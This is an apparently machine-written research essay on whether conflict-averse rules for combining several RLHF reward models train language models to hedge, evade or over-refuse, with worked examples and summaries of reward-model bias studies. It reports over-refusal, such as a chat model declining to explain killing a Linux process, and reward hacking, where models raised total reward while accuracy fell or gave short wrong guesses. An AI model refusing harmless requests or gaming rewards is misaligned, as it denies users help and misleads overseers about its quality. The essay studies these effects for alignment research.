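# Do conflict-averse ways of combining reward models train hedging and evasive answers?

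## Combining reward models, and what counts as an evasive answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, already trained on large amounts of text, so that it gives answers people prefer. To do this, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how well they match those preferences. Many developers now use several reward models, which often give the same answer conflicting scores. An aggregation rule combines the scores, or the gradients computed from them, into one training signal. Conflict-averse aggregation rules favour answers that no reward model scores badly, or training steps that make no reward model's scores much worse. These rules may train language models to give noncommittal answers, because such answers seldom get a very low score from any reward model.

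### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model usually starts from pairs. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

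$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score a reward model gives would change none of its predictions, so its zero point is arbitrary, and separately trained reward models don't share one. Adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks answers, because every answer's total shifts by the same amount. But it can change the result of any rule that picks the lowest of several models' scores, because it can change which score is lowest.

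The language model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. As Lambert writes it, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two distributions have come apart, and $\beta$ sets the price. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. An answer that the starting model almost never gives therefore needs a large advantage in reward before it becomes common.

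### Why developers use several reward models

Helpfulness and safety conflict on some prompts, and many developers score them separately. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes one reward model for each. *Safe RLHF* (2023) pairs a reward model for helpfulness with a "cost model" for harm. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes sorting general prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set and applying only the matching reward model to each, so no single answer has both a helpfulness score and a safety score to combine.

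Researchers also train copies of one reward model on the same data with different random seeds, to find out how far its scores can be trusted. Others want a separate reward model for each of several groups of people. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) treat groups with different political views, for example, as weighting the same objectives differently.

### Error and genuine difference

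Reward models can disagree because they estimate the same thing and err differently, or because they measure different things.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, isolated error of the first sort. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had each score the same answers on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance on accepted answers ran from 3.81 for chat prompts to 5.14 for safety prompts, a standard deviation of roughly two points. Part of this variance came from the arbitrary zero point of the scores. The gap between an accepted and a rejected answer varied less, with a mean variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. They also built a toy problem with three possible answers, in which the worst answer had the highest but least reliable estimated score. A policy that ignored reliability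 ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, and taking the variances into account cut that to 0.15%. Caution helps in such a case because there is one true score, and a high estimate with a wide spread may be due to chance.

The other sort of disagreement comes from differences in people's tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and few looked like annotator errors. Annotators also disagreed about refusals. Of the contested pairs that the researchers examined in the first dataset, 20% compared two refusals and 5% compared a refusal with an answer. Standard reward models predicted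 about as large a gap between the two responses on contested pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed.

In principle, more data would distinguish disagreement caused by error from genuine difference. Extra comparisons shrink the error between copies of a reward model, but they won't make a safety score equal a helpfulness score, or one group's taste equal another's. Lowering an answer's score for disagreement is a sensible protection against error. When the difference is genuine, however, the same rule steers the policy away from every answer on which the objectives or the groups disagree, including many direct answers to contested questions. This is an inference from the form of the rules, not yet a finding about trained models. In practice, methods don't always keep the two kinds of disagreement separate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures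 limited data and annotator disagreement separately, then feeds both into a single filter that adjusts the score for confidence.

### The families of rules

| Family | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results |
| Per-answer minimum; disagreement penalty | Gives an answer its lowest score, or its average score less a charge for the spread |
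| Soft minimums; constraints | Counts low scores more heavily than high ones, or maximises one score while keeping another within a limit |
| Min-norm and conflict-averse gradients | Keeps the objectives separate and picks a training step that avoids sacrificing any of them |
| Worst-off-group objectives | Maximises the average reward of the group that fares worst |

The weighted sum is the common default and the baseline for every comparison that follows. Xiong and Singh place it at one end of a continuous family. For positive scores $r_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one, they combine

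$$r=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p\le 1.$$

At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Equally weighted scores of 1 and 9 combine to 5 at $p=1$, 1.8 at $p=-1$, and 1 in the limit.

A minimum can be applied to single answers or to averages, and the choice makes a large difference. A worst-off-group objective uses each group's average over many prompts, so a policy can suit one group on some prompts and another group on others. A per-answer minimum doesn't allow this trade-off. Gradient methods act instead on the update to the model's parameters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use one in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* because a weighted loss can miss steps that would improve every objective together.

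The baseline is also biased. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that when a judge model scores answers against a list of criteria, equal weights do not give the criteria equal influence. A criterion's influence is proportional to the gap between the scores of answers that meet it and answers that do not. With one judge, rescaling every criterion to the same gap to correct this lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

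Training on several rewards at once can also improve the easy ones while the hard ones get worse. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

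Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show most directly that the aggregation rule alone can change what a model does. They rewarded correctness and brevity. Under a plain sum, a small model answered a remainder problem with just a wrong guess, eight tokens long. They then kept both rewards but rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. A larger model trained that way solved 58% of problems within four attempts, against 22% under the sum. Their proof covers rules that treat the rewards alike and give a higher score for satisfying one of them than for satisfying none. It doesn't cover the per-answer minimum, under which an answer that satisfies only one reward still scores 0. So a weighted sum encourages at least one kind of empty answer, the short wrong guess, that a minimum would not.

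### Five behaviours, one prompt

Discussions of "evasive" models often treat several behaviours as one, and a well-known example helps to distinguish them. When asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), Llama 2's chat model declined to advise on harming "Linux processes or any other living being", in a reply that Lambert reproduces. A useful answer would have been to find the process number with the `ps` command and run `kill` followed by that number.

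| Behaviour | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Openly declining a request, rightly or wrongly | "I can't help with that." |
| Over-refusal | Declining a request that is in fact harmless | "I can't explain how to kill anything, as this could cause harm." |
| Evasion | Avoiding the question without openly declining it | "Processes are central to Linux, and managing them is a valuable skill." |
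| Hedging | Qualifying an answer or withholding a position | "It may depend on your system, but `kill` could possibly work in some cases." |
| Blandness | Loss of specific content in a fluent, relevant answer | "Identify the process and end it with the appropriate command." |

The first reply is also an over-refusal for this prompt. A refusal's wording alone doesn't show whether it is excessive, because that depends on the request.

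Researchers have workable measures for most of these. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify a reply by what it delivers, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then comply. None of the 77 refusals of harmful requests that they labelled by hand contained a hedge, so counting refusals does not measure hedging. *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates the two on separate five-point scales, and counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging if they qualify the position. The nearest tools for measuring evasion come from the study of politicians and executives. The labels in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a contest to detect political evasion, include dodging to another topic, deflecting to a tangent, answering only part of the question, and offering platitudes in place of details. The last of these is close to blandness.

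Hedging is the only behaviour on the list that is often correct. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) supplies a good standard, which is that a model should hedge a claim more strongly when it is less confident in it. By that standard, current models hedge too little as well as too much. In the tests of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. A training method that doubled the number of hedges could therefore be an improvement if the new hedges fell on wrong answers. More hedging on questions that the model reliably gets right, or where the evidence is settled, would count against the method.

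### A hypothesis that can fail

The suspicion can now take a testable form. *With the same reward models, the same data and the same distance from the starting model, a conflict-averse rule yields more unwarranted hedging, evasion or over-refusal than a weighted sum.*

Each condition rules out another explanation. If the reward models all score hedged answers highly, any rule for combining them will produce hedging. A prompt set full of borderline requests encourages refusals under any rule. Heavy training against even a single reward model can have similar effects, so it also matters how far training moves the model. Lambert lists hedging and over-refusal among the common signs of over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall, and regards it as an open question which training errors cause them. Training with two different rules may move the model different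 distances in the same number of steps, so a fair test compares them at equal KL divergence. The test should also fix in advance how the scores are put on a common scale, because an arbitrary zero point could otherwise decide the result for a rule that takes the minimum score.

The hypothesis fails if the rates are equal under those conditions, or if the weighted sum produces higher rates. It also fails if the extra hedging occurs only where the model is really unsure. Because the rules work so differently, the hypothesis may hold for one family of rules and fail for another.

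There is some reason to suspect that conflict-averse aggregation trains evasive answers, even before any test. *EvasionBench* (2026), a benchmark of executives' answers to analysts, cites a 1990 theory by Bavelas and colleagues that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences. A policy trained on the lowest of several scores is in a loosely similar position, though an analogy with human conversation is weak evidence about gradient descent. Paunova's survey, *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), goes further and states that hard safety constraints can cause over-refusal, but it offers no experiment that isolates the constraint. No published experiment seems to have changed only the aggregation rule and then measured hedging. *Multi-Reward Hacking* comes close, since it held the rewards fixed and varied the rule, but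 it used mathematics and programming tasks and measured correctness.

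## When a noncommittal answer gets the highest reward

We can use an example with three possible answers to work out when each aggregation rule favours a noncommittal one. Suppose someone asks a language model which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. One reward model scores the reply for helpfulness and another for safety, both from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Example | Helpfulness | Safety |
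|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Names the products and explains the reaction | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | 0 | 1 |
| Middle answer | "Some cleaners are hazardous, so always read the label." | $a$ | $a$ |

These invented scores make the conflict as sharp as possible. The result depends on $a$, which lies between 0 and 1. The next section covers the empirical question of what value real reward models give to noncommittal answers.

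### The threshold under each rule

With a weight of one half on each score, the weighted sum is 0.5 for compliance, 0.5 for refusal and $a$ for the middle answer. The middle answer gets the highest reward only if $a$ is above 0.5.

Under the per-answer minimum, compliance gets 0 because its safety score is 0, and refusal gets 0 because its helpfulness score is 0. The middle answer gets $a$, so it gets the highest reward whenever $a$ is above 0. Even an almost worthless reply that both reward models score at 0.01 would beat both the perfectly helpful answer and the perfectly safe one.

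A disagreement penalty falls between the two. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a version in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* where an answer's reward is the mean of its scores minus $k$ times their variance. Compliance has scores of 1 and 0, each 0.5 from their mean, so the variance is $0.5^2=0.25$ and the reward is $0.5-0.25k$. Refusal gets the same reward. The middle answer's scores are both $a$, so it has no penalty. Its reward is $a$, and it wins when $a>0.5-0.25k$.

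| Rule | Reward for compliance or refusal | Middle answer wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | $a>0.5$ |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.375 | $a>0.375$ |
| Mean − variance | 0.25 | $a>0.25$ |
| Mean − 2 × variance | 0 | $a>0$ |
| Per-answer minimum | 0 | $a>0$ |

Other researchers subtract the standard deviation instead, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did in *Helping or Herding?*. With two reward models this is the minimum under another name. If the scores are $r_1\ge r_2$, each lies $(r_1-r_2)/2$ from the mean, so that is also their (population) standard deviation, and

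$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}-\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}=r_2.$$

With more than two reward models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean can give an answer a reward below its lowest individual score. Suppose one of five reward models scores an answer 1 and the other four score it 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the answer's reward is −0.2. An answer that all five score 0 gets a reward of 0, which is higher.

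This breaks a condition that most work on multiple objectives assumes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes as a minimal requirement that raising one score without lowering any other should raise the combined result. With a variance penalty on two scores, raising the higher score lowers the reward once the gap between them exceeds $1/k$. Suppose $k=2$ and a vague version of the compliant answer has a helpfulness score of 0.5 and the same safety score of 0. Its reward is $0.25-2\times0.0625=0.125$, while the full answer gets 0. The vague answer gets the higher reward although it is no safer. The per-answer minimum would have scored them equally. If scores range from 0 to 1, keeping $k$ at 1 or below avoids the problem.

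### The minimum of averages

A worst-off-group objective also uses a minimum, but it gives the middle answer no such advantage. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $u$ runs over groups of people, each with its own reward model. The minimum is outside the expectation, so it applies to each group's average reward.

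If we treat the two reward models in the example as two groups and leave out the KL penalty for now, a policy that complies half the time and refuses the other half gets an average reward of 0.5 from each model, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets $a$ from each, so it scores higher only if $a$ is above 0.5, just as under the weighted sum. No other policy changes this threshold. If a policy gives the middle answer with probability $m$, the mean of its two averages is $(1-m)/2+am$, which never exceeds the larger of 0.5 and $a$, and the minimum of the two averages cannot exceed their mean.

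The per-answer minimum gives the half-and-half policy a value of 0, because each answer the policy gives has a lowest score of 0. So two objectives that both use "the minimum" can give the same policy completely different values. The effect on noncommittal answers depends on whether a rule takes the minimum of each answer's scores or of the average scores.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, applying the rule to average outcomes is called "scalarised expected returns", and averaging the rule's value over single outcomes is called "expected scalarised returns". The two are the same for a weighted sum, but *AETDICE* (2026) notes that they can differ for a nonlinear rule. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and the average journey matters,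 but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

At each round, the training procedure in *MaxMin-RLHF* finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy on that group's reward model alone. In the example, an update for helpfulness favours compliance, which scores 1, over the middle answer, which scores $a$. Safety then has the lower average, so the next update favours refusal, and neither update ranks the middle answer first.

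However, a coin flip is a poor way to handle a dangerous request, because someone who wants the recipe can ask again. The *Practical Guide* gives similar cases in which random choice is unacceptable, such as picking a patient's medicine by chance or using a reservoir policy that might open the dam gates and flood the town below. Because rewards are also averaged over prompts, a policy can instead comply with one request and refuse another, without randomness, and still average 0.5 from each reward model. Whether it complies with and refuses the right requests depends on how the scores vary between prompts.

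An experiment by Xiong and Singh suggests that, for trained language models too, it matters whether the rule is applied to average rewards or to each answer. They used a rule between the sum and the minimum ($p=0.5$ in their family) and measured how far each policy's average rewards were from a target. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their method, which applies the rule to averages, ended 0.015 from the target, while a policy trained with the same rule applied to each answer ended 1.314 away. The setup favours their method, because the target is itself defined on averages and because the per-answer version had to replace negative scores with zero, which they suspect weakened its training signal. They did not measure hedging.

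A rule can also be applied to parts of an answer. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a third criterion, which applies the rule at every step and then adds up the results. Suppose two reward models scored each sentence separately, and an answer contained one useful but risky sentence, scored (1, 0), and one cautious but useless sentence, scored (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), with a minimum of 1. Taking the minimum for each sentence first gives 0 and 0, which add up to 0. This would penalise even an answer that gives direct help and then a warning.

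### Adding the KL penalty

So far the best answer has taken everything. With the KL penalty, the other answers keep some probability. The formula for the best policy, from the previous section, follows from a short calculation, which *EXACT* (2026) sets out in full. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, which requires

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

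for every answer $y$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $\pi$ gives the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the total over all answers. The penalised objective is strictly concave, so there is only one such policy.

Suppose $a=0.4$, $\beta=0.2$ and each answer starts with probability one third. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so each answer's share is its value of $e^{r/0.2}$ divided by the sum of all three values. The middle answer's value is $e^{0.4/0.2}=e^2\approx7.39$ under every rule, and only the values for compliance and refusal differ between rules.

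| Rule | Compliance and refusal, each | Middle answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $e^{0.5/0.2}\approx12.18$ | $7.39/(12.18+12.18+7.39)\approx23\%$ |
| Mean − variance | $e^{0.25/0.2}\approx3.49$ | $7.39/(3.49+3.49+7.39)\approx51\%$ |
| Per-answer minimum | $e^{0}=1$ | $7.39/(1+1+7.39)\approx79\%$ |

The weighted sum and the minimum of averages both cut the middle answer's share from its starting 33% to 23%, while the other two rules raise it. The sum's best policy complies and refuses equally often, so its two average rewards are equal and taking the lower one doesn't change the result.

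The share of refusals, by contrast, falls from 38% under the sum to 11% under the per-answer minimum, which penalises a useless refusal as heavily as a dangerous answer. A researcher who counted only refusals would conclude that the minimum had made the model less evasive.

These figures hold $\beta$ fixed, but the hypothesis requires every policy to move the same distance from the starting model. Measured in KL divergence with natural logarithms, the sum's policy has moved 0.024, the variance penalty's 0.069 and the minimum's 0.433. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.89 for the minimum, or 0.33 for the variance penalty, brings both down to 0.024. The middle answer's share is then 44% under either rule, still above the 23% under the sum. In this example, the variance penalty and the minimum change the policy in the same direction, and their shares at fixed $\beta$ (51% and 79%) differ only because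 the minimum has a stronger effect.

The result also depends on the starting model's probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the starting model complies 80% of the time, refuses 15% and gives the middle answer 5%, the middle answer's share becomes 3% under the sum, 10% under mean minus variance and 28% under the minimum. The middle answer is still about nine times as likely under the minimum as under the sum, but it is no longer the majority under any of the three rules. The same paper notes that practical training algorithms only approximate this objective, so the percentages indicate the direction of the incentives and do not predict how often a trained model would give each answer.

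### Weights, scales and zero points

Under a weighted sum, the middle answer gets the highest reward most easily when the weights are equal. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, compliance gets $w$, refusal gets $1-w$, and the middle answer still gets $a$. The middle answer therefore gets the highest reward only if $a$ is greater than the larger weight. That threshold is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.7 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If $a$ is below 0.5, the middle answer can't get the highest reward under any weights.

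Passing over the middle option can be a drawback. The 2014 survey describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but that site might not get the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights. The owner would then need a nonlinear rule to select it. Likewise, a developer wants some middle answers, but the example doesn't show how to distinguish a fair compromise from an empty one.

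*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward weights are an unreliable control because the scores differ in scale, distribution and calibration. If helpfulness ran from 0 to 10 while safety stayed between 0 and 1, the equal-weight sum would give compliance 5 and the middle answer $5.5a$, raising the middle answer's threshold to 0.91. The threshold under the minimum would stay the same, because compliance and refusal would each still have a zero score. The variance penalty is the most sensitive to scale, because variance grows with the square of the scale. If both scores ran from 0 to 10, compliance would get $5-25k$ and the middle answer $10a$. Setting $k=0.5$, which put the threshold at 0.375 before, would then let the middle answer win at any value of $a$. A reported value of $k$ therefore means little unless the paper also gives the spread of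 the scores.

Liang and colleagues also argue that merging several rewards into one signal produces a compromise policy that serves every preference badly. The example contains two kinds of compromise. When $a$ is below 0.5, the sum favours a policy that mixes full compliance and outright refusal, though neither answer is itself a compromise. The per-answer minimum favours an answer that is itself a compromise, and only this second kind is hedging or blandness.

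The problem with taking the minimum is that the scores' zero points are arbitrary. If a constant $c$ is added to every helpfulness score, the minimum selects the middle answer only if $a > |c|$. With $a=0.4$ and $c=0.5$, the lowest scores are 0 for compliance, 0.5 for refusal and 0.4 for the middle answer, so refusal wins. With $c=-0.5$, they are 0, −0.5 and −0.1, so compliance wins. A meaningless offset can therefore determine whether the rule favours refusing, complying or hedging.

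Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the offset can also vary from prompt to prompt. To constrain it, they added a term to each reward model's training that pushes the two scores in every compared pair to sum to zero. In this example, one model would score compliance at 0.5 and refusal at −0.5, and the other would do the reverse, which preserves the original result.

Other conventions don't preserve it. In their theory, Xiong and Singh assume that every objective has the same average reward under some known baseline policy. Suppose the baseline complies 80% of the time and refuses 20%. Its average helpfulness is 0.8 and its average safety is 0.2, so making the averages equal lowers the helpfulness reward by 0.6 relative to the safety reward. The middle answer then has the highest minimum reward only if $a$ is above 0.6. Below that, compliance, the baseline's usual answer, has the highest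 minimum.

### A better answer, and prompts without conflict

The three-answer example leaves out the reply that most people would want. A good answer to the question about cleaners might name the products to keep apart and say what to do after breathing the fumes, without explaining how to produce more gas. Suppose both reward models score it 0.8. Its mean is 0.8, its variance is 0 and its minimum is 0.8, so it wins under every rule as long as $a$ is lower. With four equally likely starting answers and $\beta=0.2$ as before, the shares are:

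| Rule | Good answer | Middle answer | Compliance and refusal together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Mean − variance | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Per-answer minimum | 85% | 12% | 3% |

The conflict-averse rules now do better than the sum because they move probability away from the two contested answers, mostly to the good one. All three rules raise the ratio of the good answer's probability to the middle answer's by the same factor, $e^{(0.8-0.4)/0.2}\approx7.4$, because the reward models agree about both answers.

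Because of that factor, the middle answer stays more likely than the good answer if the starting model gives the good answer less than about one seventh as often. For example, if the good answer starts at 0.1% and each of the others at 33.3%, the per-answer minimum raises the good answer only to 1.7% and the middle answer to 77%. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a similar case with five answers, where the best answer is very rare in the starting model. Giving it the whole reward barely increases its probability and leaves good answers that were already common unrewarded.

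Sampling makes rare answers even harder to reinforce. If an answer has a probability of 0.1%, a training step that draws 16 answers to the prompt has only a 1.6% chance of including it, and an answer that is never sampled earns no reward. Choosing from a much larger set avoids this problem. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, and a set of that size would almost certainly include the good answer. The harm from a conflict-averse rule therefore depends on which answers are sampled, as well as on the value of $a$.

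On many prompts the reward models don't conflict. If both give compliance 1, refusal 0 and the middle answer $a$, the mean and the minimum are the same and the variance is zero, so every rule yields the same policy. A more common case is probably a harmless request, such as the earlier one about killing a Linux process. The direct answer should score (1, 1) and a refusal (0, 1), since refusing is safe but useless. The mean still gives the refusal 0.5, and with $a=0.4$, $\beta=0.2$ and equal starting probabilities, the refusal makes up 7% of answers. The per-answer minimum gives it 0 and cuts its share to below 1%, so here the conflict-averse rule reduces over-refusal.

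That result requires a safety model that recognises the request as harmless. If the word "kill" leads it to score the direct answer 0, the scores match the original example, and the minimum again favours the middle answer. Taking the minimum should therefore produce extra noncommittal answers on prompts where the reward models conflict, whether for good reason or by mistake, and no extra ones where they agree. An experiment could check this by comparing the two sets of prompts, though the difference might be smaller in practice. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit it learns on prompts where the reward models conflict could spread to the rest.

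## How raters and reward models score hedged, vague and refusing answers

In the three-answer example, every result depended on $a$, the score that both reward models give the middle answer. Real reward models don't score from 0 to 1, but a simple conversion puts them on that scale. Take two opposed answers, such as full compliance and refusal, and count the one with the higher score as 1 and the other as 0. The middle answer's position is then

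$$a=\frac{r_{\text{middle}}-r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}}}.$$

The middle answer scores worse than both of the others when $a$ is below 0 and better than both when $a$ is above 1. Each reward model has its own $a$, and under the per-answer minimum the result depends on the lower value. Most experiments compare only two answers at a time, so they indicate whether $a$ is likely to be high or low, but not its value.

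### Vague answers often score as well as specific ones

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared vague and specific answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on natural language processing. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote an answer as a broad overview that touched on many aspects without detail. It then rewrote the overview to go deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length, so the two versions differed mainly in how specific they were. When the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions, the specific answer discussed what transformer models had changed, while the vague one went through headings such as data, applications and ongoing challenges.

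Four open reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. Human labellers chose it much less often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is more often than random choice would. Three commercial language models acting as judges also chose vague answers more often than people did. Three of the paper's authors supplied the human labels because the questions needed expertise. They knew what the study was looking for, so they may have marked vagueness down more readily than ordinary raters would.

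If the specific answer counts as 1, then $a$ was above 1 in most of these pairs. With only 100 questions, 61% is not far from an even split, so it is safer to conclude that losing the detail lowered an answer's rating little or not at all. The overviews were also long, fluent and on topic, and a one-line platitude such as "always read the label" might do much worse. The bias seems to be learned, since training the reward models further on 1,000 examples that ranked a vague answer below a better one made them choose vague answers less often, by about 30 percentage points.

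### Explicit hedges usually lower the score

Adding words of doubt can lower a reply's score. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, with replies worded in 30 different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's...") −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording gives a predicted preference of 99.7% for the plain version. Emphatic wording also scored lower than plain wording, so this model rewarded plainness more than confidence.

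Human raters showed a much weaker bias against hedging. In the comparison datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Even this difference may overstate raters' dislike of hedging, because the datasets don't control for quality, and people or models may hedge when their answers are poor. The reward model's large penalty may also be partly due to the test, in which the hedge made up most of a very short reply.

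*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) criticises human feedback more strongly. It argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, so training favours confident, fluent answers over true ones. The essay offers no measurements of its own. The counts by Zhou and colleagues show a bias in the same direction, but they suggest that raters are only slightly biased and that reward models can then exaggerate the bias.

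Newer reward models also penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and leaving others plain. A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. In each of those new errors, a hedged correct answer scored below a plain wrong one, which puts $a$ below 0 on a scale where the plain correct answer is 1 and the plain wrong answer is 0.

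The researchers also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. An ideal reward model would score the "high" label best when the answer was right and the "low" label best when it was wrong. The correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness ranged from 0.001 to 0.35, so the label a reward model scored best had little to do with accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher numerical confidence.

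These experiments add a hedge and change nothing else, but real answers rarely differ only in the hedge. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that models can also write more when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, at least up to about 100 tokens, so the extra length may offset some of the penalty for hedging. The experiments also don't cover every kind of hedge. A reward model might score "I'm not entirely sure", which admits ignorance, quite differently from "researchers disagree about this", which is a claim about the world.

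A policy can make an answer inoffensive by leaving out details or by adding expressions of doubt. On this evidence, reward models penalise expressions of doubt but largely fail to penalise missing details. If conflict-averse rules do produce noncommittal answers, those answers are therefore more likely to be vague than hedged, and a researcher who counted phrases such as "I'm not sure" could miss them.

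### The same wording can gain or lose points

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied longer conversational answers by training 11 language models with reinforcement learning in three simulated settings. In one, the model acted as a therapist for people with continuing problems such as substance abuse. In another, it acted as a general chatbot advising people who were considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The third involved political questions. A separate language model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be, and half of the users wanted encouragement or agreement.

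The researchers then fitted a linear regression of the reward on the wording of 15,636 answers to those users. The regression also included a score for how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, how closely it matched the user's ideology.

| Feature of the answer | Therapy | General advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution ("before making", "consequences") | Lower reward | Lower reward | Lower reward |
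| Plain refusal ("I cannot") | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Referral to a professional | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher |
| Contrast ("however", "critics argue") | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Questions to the user | Higher | Higher | No effect |

Cautious wording had the largest effect of any wording in the therapy and advice settings. In therapy, its effect was even larger than that of the score for encouraging harm. The researchers had expected contrasting wording to lower the reward in politics, because these users wanted agreement. But many of the answers they read mentioned the opposing view first and then used "however" to explain why the user was right. Counting "however" as a hedge would therefore have wrongly suggested that these users liked balanced answers.

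Asking questions such as "What do you feel when you smoke?" can be good practice, but it also lets a model avoid giving advice. Asking questions raised the reward in both settings where users were seeking advice.

These are associations within the 11 models' answers, and the regression included only users who wanted encouragement. Users who wanted to be talked out of smoking would presumably value caution more. The reward also came from a language model's estimate of user satisfaction, and a second language model's estimate often differed.

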